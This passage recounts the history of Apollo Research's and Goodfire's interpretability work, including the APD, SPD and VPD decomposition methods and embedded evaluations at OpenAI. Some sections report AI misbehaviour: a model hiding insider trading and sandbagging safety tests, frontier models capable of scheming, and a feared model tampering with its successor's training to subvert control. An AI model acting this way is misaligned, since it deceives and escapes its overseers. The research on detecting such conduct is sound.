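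**Simplicity** prevents the trivial answer in which one component contains the whole network. The team measured a component's complexity by the ranks of its weight matrices. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it can act on, and rank 1 is the simplest possible. Rank changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot reduce it directly. APD therefore penalises the matrices' singular values λ, which measure how strongly they act in each direction:

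L_simplicity = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ |λ_c|^p

Here s_c(x) is 1 if component c is active and 0 otherwise, the inner sum covers the component's singular values across all layers, and p is usually below 1. The full loss is L_faithfulness + β·L_minimality + α·L_simplicity.

Bushnaq derived these objectives from the principle that the best explanation is the shortest. Naming one active component out of C takes log₂(C) bits, and describing its activity takes another α bits per rank. Suppose two rank-1 pieces are always active together. Listing them separately takes 2·log₂(C) + 2α bits, but listing them as one component takes only log₂(C) + 2α, so APD should merge them. α sets how finely APD divides the network. When α is zero, all the components merge back into the original network, and as α grows, every component tends towards rank 1.

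It must also be possible to remove inactive components in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Otherwise, someone could pick any set of unrelated networks that each do one task well, then add a final component that makes the sum equal θ\*. One component would be enough for each input, but the components would have nothing to do with how the original network works. APD's attributions only estimate whether this requirement is met.

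### A worked example

Anthropic's toy model of superposition shows what APD should find. The network receives five features, squeezes them into two dimensions and tries to recover them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a matrix with two rows and five columns. After training, the columns often form a regular polygon. Suppose they form a pentagon:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
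|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dimension | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second dimension | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

The natural components are five rank-1 matrices, Z₁ to Z₅, that add up to W. Each keeps one column of W and has zeros everywhere else. A standard method such as singular value decomposition could not find them, because W has rank 2, which limits that method to two components.

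When features 1 and 2 are active, x = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). W maps x to (1.31, 0.95), and Wᵀ maps that point to (1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50). Adding a bias of −0.31 to each output lowers the first two values to 1, and the ReLU sets the negative values to 0. The result is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), a perfect reconstruction of x.

The attribution formula gives about 1.04 for Z₁ and Z₂ and zero for the other three components. With k = 2, APD would therefore keep Z₁ + Z₂. This sum produces the same point, (1.31, 0.95), and the same final output, so the other three components were unnecessary for this input.

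When features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours on the pentagon, are both active, the full network wrongly outputs 0.31 for feature 2 and zero for everything else. Z₁ and Z₃ alone output only zeros, so even the right components do not reproduce the network's mistake. The team suspected that this kind of interference made APD hard to train with only two dimensions.

### What APD recovered in toy models

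APD found the five expected components, and it also worked on a larger version with 40 features in 10 dimensions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* reports an average cosine similarity between the recovered and true columns of 0.998 in the small model and 0.996 in the larger one, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But the recovered columns were too short, at about 89% of their true length in the small model and 94% in the larger one.

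The second test used a network with 50 neurons that had learned to approximate 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x), so the computation for each function was spread over several neurons. APD started with 130 components, to allow for some becoming permanently inactive during training, and found one for each of the 100 functions. Braun and Heimersheim checked the result by removing half of the components at random. The error stayed low when they kept the components for the active inputs and rose sharply when they removed those components. Some components also computed part of a second function.

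A third network spread the same task over two layers of 25 neurons each. APD found components that crossed both layers, but more of them combined two functions. APD was especially hard to train on a small network that the team had built by hand, and they described their published example as cherry-picked.

These results show that APD can recover known mechanisms, including ones spread over many neurons or layers. They are weaker evidence that it could find unknown mechanisms, because the team chose k by searching for the value that recovered the mechanisms they knew were there, which nobody can do with a real language model.

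### Objections and Sharkey's replies

Sharkey had left Apollo by the time Filan interviewed him. He agreed that sensitivity to settings was one of APD's main problems and said he wanted to get rid of k altogether. Filan asked whether the principle of shortest description should determine the number of components. Sharkey thought it could improve on the current choice, but expected that some trade-off between accuracy, simplicity and the number of active components would remain.

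Another obstacle was the computing resources APD required. Each component needs as much memory as the original network, and in the worst case the resources needed grow with the square of the network's size. Sharkey replied that the team had put theory before efficiency, and that he expected to need perhaps twice as many components as there are mechanisms, not a hundred times as many. The paper adds that SAEs could require just as many resources for this purpose, since researchers would need one for every layer and then have to work out the connections between them. The comparison is fair only if APD can also work on large models, which it could not yet do.

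Filan also thought the tests were too much about representing features and not enough about computing with them. Sharkey shared this concern and suggested adding a rotation between the two halves of the superposition model. APD should then find one component for the rotation, which every input uses, as well as the separate columns. He could not remember whether his team had got this to work.

Another objection was that APD might treat parts that always work together as one part. Filan gave the example of a car, whose steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever someone drives. Sharkey answered that the right division depends on what the car is for and on the situations considered, and he accepted that APD therefore needs a wide range of inputs. He also accepted that in networks trained on tasks such as modular addition, every mechanism might always be active, in which case APD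 would return the whole network. This limits its value as a general tool, although he expected language models to be easier to divide.

The gradients were unreliable. If an attention head is already focused entirely on one word, a small change to its weights may have no effect, even though removing them would matter a great deal. Sharkey was keen to replace gradients. He was also not fully happy with the measure of simplicity, which still treats layers as special.

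He was more confident about the general approach. To explain patterns among features, such as those for the days of the week, he suggested that related features point in similar directions because the network later applies the same computation to them. For example, Einstein and lederhosen might lie close together because both need "German" processing. He admitted that the components might have an unexplained geometry of their own. He hoped that within three months to three years there would be a version that could handle larger models. By May 2026, his team considered a successor, VPD, more or less ready for this, as they wrote in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

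### Probes for deception

While APD was limited to toy models, Apollo also tested existing white-box methods on deception. Its researchers used probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to recognise a given property in a model's activations. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill was first author of the resulting 2025 paper. In its December report, Apollo names Sharkey in connection with the *Open Problems* review, but not with this project.

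*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One used logistic regression, which learns a weight for each activation. Another used the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples, and a third used SAE features. The researchers then tested the probes on situations where the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests, which were unlike the training examples.

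Logistic regression was the best probe for distinguishing deceptive responses from text unrelated to deception, but the probes were about equally good at telling deceptive responses from honest ones. SAE features therefore offered no clear advantage on the task that mattered most to Apollo. In December 2024, Apollo judged from preliminary results that probes could be one of several layers of defence but were "not reliable enough on their own".

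This was the closest Apollo had come to its 2023 plan. It was now trying a white-box tool on a behavioural test for deception, the insider-trading scenario that its own evaluators had created. But a probe finds a pattern that correlates with deception in its training examples, and does not explain how the model produces the deception. Sharkey told Filan that he hoped weight-based methods would eventually support stronger claims about deception, because the weights determine how a model behaves on new inputs.

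Apollo's two arms were still separate in its work on frontier models. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before release and found that several frontier models were capable of scheming. It recommended monitoring the most capable models' written reasoning, which does not require understanding their internals.

### The *Open Problems* review

A large philanthropic donor had asked Apollo to propose a programme to support mechanistic interpretability. To survey the field for this proposal, Sharkey wrote and coordinated a review with 28 co-authors, including researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. The review appeared in January 2025 as a synthesis "on behalf of Schmidt Sciences", a philanthropic organisation and presumably the donor. A journal published it that September.

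Sharkey and colleagues concluded that the field still had "considerable distance to cover" before it met most of its scientific and engineering goals. They divided reverse-engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. The first step was still a central problem. Sparse dictionaries were the most popular method, but they had high reconstruction errors, took a lot of compute to use on large models and sometimes lacked the concepts researchers needed. For instance, SAEs trained on general text usually had no good feature for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on conversations did.

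The review traced many of these difficulties to weak theory. Researchers had no satisfactory definition of "feature", and nobody knew whether the superposition hypothesis was true or merely useful. The review recommended linking interpretability to theories of how networks generalise, and studying models designed to be easier to take apart.

The review also covered the uses of interpretability, such as monitoring models for dangerous reasoning and predicting how they will behave in new situations, and the difficulty of turning technical progress into policy. Apollo worked on a similar combination of subjects. The review's criticisms of SAEs were less one-sided than those in the team's papers. Researchers disagreed about whether feature splitting was a problem, and the review acknowledged that a confused concept can still be useful in practice. Its opening note says that its views are not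 necessarily those of every author.

### The bid to become an independent centre

In the December 2024 report, Apollo argued that most interpretability research followed directions similar to those of the frontier AI companies. It wanted an organisation outside these companies to improve interpretability methods, look for flaws in them and pursue different ideas. Apollo's leaders wrote that they "would like to become that organization" and were looking for a large funder to support the effort.

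The argument for independence was reasonable, because if most researchers follow the same approach and it fails, few will have an alternative ready. Apollo's record was less conclusive. Its researchers had helped to develop SAEs and had then been unusually frank about the method's faults, but their proposed replacement was still unpublished and had worked only on toy models. A funder would have been paying for long-term basic research with no guarantee of a usable tool.

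Apollo Research already had difficulty paying for its existing work. Its income came from foundations, individual donors and contracts with governments and AI companies, and on average it had enough money for nine months. It was still looking for long-term philanthropic donors who would give at least a million dollars a year. Fundraising still took up much of its leaders' time, and Apollo said this was the only challenge from its first-year review that it had been unable to resolve. It had hired five more people in six months, all of them its first choices, but said it needed more money to expand and to raise its uncompetitive salaries.

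## The move to Goodfire in 2025 and what followed

In the first half of 2025, Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq left Apollo for Goodfire and took their research on parameter decomposition with them. The *Open Problems* review, published in late January, still gives an Apollo address for Sharkey. In the AXRP interview, released on 3 June, Filan introduced him as a Goodfire researcher who had recently left Apollo.

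### Why the team left

Sharkey explained the move in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said his team's job at Apollo had been to find out whether reading a model's internals could help detect deception without relying on its outputs. He and his colleagues then decided that Apollo should "double down on the evals side of things", which left his team "a bit in the lurch". He said they all agreed that this was the right step, and added that he was still "somewhat involved" with Apollo.

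This is one participant's account, and it does not explain why Apollo preferred evaluations. Apollo may have done so because its evaluators were already testing frontier models before release, while its interpretability researchers had a method that worked only on toy networks. If no funder came forward for the independent interpretability centre that Apollo had proposed in December 2024, evaluations were the easier of the two areas to keep.

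Goodfire was a natural place for Sharkey to go because he had introduced Tom McGrath, one of Apollo's official advisers, to Eric Ho, and the two went on to co-found the company. Sharkey described himself as a "B character" in its founding. He recalled making the introduction perhaps six months before Apollo decided to focus on evaluations.

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, suggested that Goodfire's $50 million funding round of April 2025 had also made the offer more attractive, and that private money could let the team scale up its research in a way philanthropy might not. Sharkey agreed completely. He was answering a leading question and had already given other reasons, so his answer is weak evidence that funding was the deciding factor. But this kind of research needs a lot of computing power, and the team's later work on language models needed far more than its toy experiments.

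### Random masks instead of gradients

Sharkey still wanted to study weights, and he explained why with an example on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. A researcher might find that a network's activations differ slightly between cats in two positions. But the network may process both as cats and never use the difference, so a method that analyzes only activations could report two cat features where the network has one. Sharkey therefore wanted to identify the computations first and use them to decide which distinctions matter.

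The team's next method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), came out in June 2025. The announcement, Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, thanks colleagues at Apollo, "where much of the foundational work was carried out". SPD keeps the aims of attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) but changes how it finds the parts of a network that matter for a given input:

1. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Each one reads from a single direction in the activations and writes to another.
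2. Small networks learn to predict each subcomponent's causal importance, g, on the current input. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent is necessary, and 0 means that it should be possible to remove it.
3. SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask, m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. It runs the network with these masked weights and trains the subcomponents and the predictions so that the output stays close to the original. A separate penalty pushes the importance values down.

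A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. One with an importance of 0.25 has a mask of 0.55 when r is 0.4. When the predictor gives too low an importance to a subcomponent that the network needs, the mask weakens that subcomponent, the output changes, and training raises the predicted importance.

SPD addressed several faults that Sharkey had admitted in APD. It doesn't rely on gradients or require researchers to choose k, and its subcomponents take up much less memory than APD's full-size components.

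The team gave SPD 20 subcomponents to decompose the toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions. SPD found the five correct directions and shrank the other fifteen subcomponents almost to nothing. It also avoided making the recovered columns too short, as APD tended to do. The researchers then added an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, to the middle of the model, a test close to the one Sharkey had proposed to Filan. SPD found one subcomponent for each feature and the minimum number needed for the identity matrix. It also worked on three-layer networks with mechanisms spread across layers, which APD could not handle reliably.

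Goodfire acknowledged that SPD was still somewhat sensitive to its settings and that researchers would need another step to group subcomponents into complete mechanisms. The team had tested it only on networks whose mechanisms they already knew.

### Decomposing a whole language model

The third method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), removed that last limitation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Sharkey posted on LessWrong on 5 May 2026, applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Sharkey managed the project, planned the paper and analysed the attention layers. Bushnaq devised the adversarial training and most of the theory, while Braun and Oliver Clive-Griffin ran the software.

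SPD chooses its masks at random, and VPD's main change is to also search for the masks that do the most damage. Suppose 10,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each change an output by 0.001, half of them upwards and half downwards. Random masks will usually shift the total by only about 0.03, because the changes mostly cancel out. VPD's search can find a mask that removes all the upward ones, which shifts the total by 5. A decomposition may therefore pass the random test even though parts it labels as unimportant do important computation.

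Bushnaq and colleagues wanted this stricter test so that they could combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one sentence and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both, which they won't if the extra subcomponents interfere. If the sets do combine, researchers could build up from single sentences to an account of the whole model.

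VPD also corrects a fault that Sharkey noticed, in which one subcomponent did two unrelated jobs. The team added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is important. A subcomponent that is important at 200 positions in a text gets a penalty of 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530. Two subcomponents that are important at 100 positions each get a total penalty of about 1,332, so training favours giving the two jobs to separate subcomponents. The team was not confident that this was the best measure of simplicity.

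The researchers decomposed the model's 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each position in a text, or 2.1% of those in use. The method required a second, much larger network to predict causal importance. Going by its published dimensions, that network has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model.

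The team measured how much of the model's ability the decomposition preserved by checking how much of its training the original model had needed to reach the decomposed model's loss.

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones in full, others at random strength | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
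| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The team compared these figures with the 10% for the SAE in GPT-4. VPD's score is more impressive because VPD replaces nearly the whole model, while the SAE replaced only one layer. But the two models differ so much in size and training that the comparison is only a rough guide. The 11.8% is more sobering, because it means that an explanation using only the parts VPD identifies as necessary loses most of what the model gained from the later stages of its training.

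It resisted adversarial masks poorly. The KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 steps to improve its masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Removing certain combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents can therefore severely distort the model's output.

The researchers suggested that a decomposition should be robust enough for the changes people would actually want to make to a model. They did not think it should withstand every attack, because unused parts of a network always interfere with one another a little, and a strong enough adversary can add up these tiny effects, as in the example with 10,000 subcomponents. The standard is sensible, but nobody can apply it until someone works out how much robustness it requires. The researchers said they didn't know whether VPD was already robust enough for explanations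 to be combined.

When the researchers trained each method in its usual way, VPD preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. When they trained the methods for the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it was less sensitive to the choice of objective. It also had less feature splitting.

VPD was most distinctive in the attention layers, which researchers had struggled to divide into meaningful parts. Its subcomponents typically spanned several attention heads, and many had specific roles. One pair, for example, detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The team also traced how the model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets. They edited a single subcomponent by hand to change which emoticons the model predicts.

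These examples have little to do with deception. The Cognitive Revolution's notes on the interview suggest that deception might appear in many directions in a network's activations, and that parameter decomposition might be better than SAEs at isolating the function behind them. The VPD study did not test this. Its diagrams show which subcomponents influence which others, but not the calculation that connects them, so nobody can compute the model's answer from a diagram alone.

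### Disputes over reverse engineering

On 10 June 2025, shortly before SPD came out, Sharkey published a post called *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. The term "pre-paradigmatic" comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who used it for a science that has not yet settled on a shared framework. Researchers can share a framework, such as the superposition hypothesis, and still find that it is failing, so Sharkey's position need not conflict with the *Open Problems* review, which criticised the field for being unable to define a "feature".

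Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers argued against ambitious reverse engineering that December. VPD partly supports both sides. It shows that researchers can split a real language model into parts with recognisable functions, which APD could not do. But the model is tiny by current standards, the explanation is incomplete, and the helper network is larger than the model. Someone who needs a safety tool soon has good reason to start with simpler methods, such as the probes Apollo had tested.

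Sharkey's forum profile listed only one post between December 2025 and June 2026, the VPD paper. The paper is at best an indirect reply to Google DeepMind, because it demonstrates progress but does not argue that full reverse engineering is the best use of researchers' time.

It is also unclear what full reverse engineering would mean. Filan asked Sharkey whether APD looks for a true set of mechanisms or merely the most convenient description. Sharkey was undecided, but suggested that even when researchers design a toy network themselves, what they call the true explanation may just be the shortest one. If so, one decomposition can be better than another but none can be simply correct, and critics can fairly ask what purpose the better one is better for.

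Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who works at Goodfire, raised another challenge in October 2026 when he argued that neurons are easier to understand than the superposition hypothesis had implied. If he is right, researchers may have less need for complicated methods of taking networks apart.

Others had already found evidence for this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that a language model's MLP neurons were as sparse a set of features as those from SAEs. They used this result to trace circuits directly through neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that superposition is still unproven in large language models. A neuron can respond to several unrelated things for other reasons, and dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

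This is a greater problem for SAEs than for parameter decomposition. Sharkey had told Filan that networks seem to have some tendency to align with their neurons, and that APD should recover this alignment where it exists. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes a similar argument for VPD, which rearranges the original weights without assuming what form the computation takes. It briefly acknowledges a paper from Transluce, presumably the one by Arora and colleagues, which argued that neurons give a more compact description than people had thought. If neurons work almost as well, the extra work VPD requires is harder to justify. The VPD paper's comparisons are with transcoders, so they don't settle this.

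Sharkey has since partly moved away from his own method. On his current mentor page for the MATS programme, he writes that his team is "not yet confident" that it is looking for the right type of description. He thinks part of the answer may be computational manifolds, continuous shapes such as the circle on which a model places the days of the week. These might describe a computation more briefly than SAE features or VPD's subcomponents, and he asks his students to at least take them into account in their projects.

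### Apollo and Goodfire in 2026

In May 2026, Apollo, by then a public benefit corporation, set out priorities that did not include an interpretability team. Its website now lists science, monitoring and governance as its areas of work. Apollo also offers Watcher, a product for monitoring AI systems.

Apollo still asks for access to more than a model's outputs, as its founders did, but it now emphasises access to the whole development process. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. A misaligned model could do harm while a company is still using it internally, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot judge from the model alone. Apollo therefore wants evaluators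 to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

It soon got a limited version of this. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

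Apollo plans to publish two reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the conditions for publishing them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers how these restrictions limit its conclusions.

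Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but considered it weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and might leave it unable to answer its main questions, EconoTimes reported on 4 December in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In 2023, Evan Hubinger had warned Apollo about this kind of difficulty.

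Goodfire has had less trouble attracting money and interest. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million funding round that valued the company at $1.25 billion. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for several times that valuation. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire repeatedly while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches that summer. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more useful on its own.

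Under the November agreement, Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. Apollo's founders had wanted this kind of white-box access for auditors, but Goodfire will use it mainly to advise OpenAI's own researchers. It also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Goodfire's independence is also limited because Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, is an investor.
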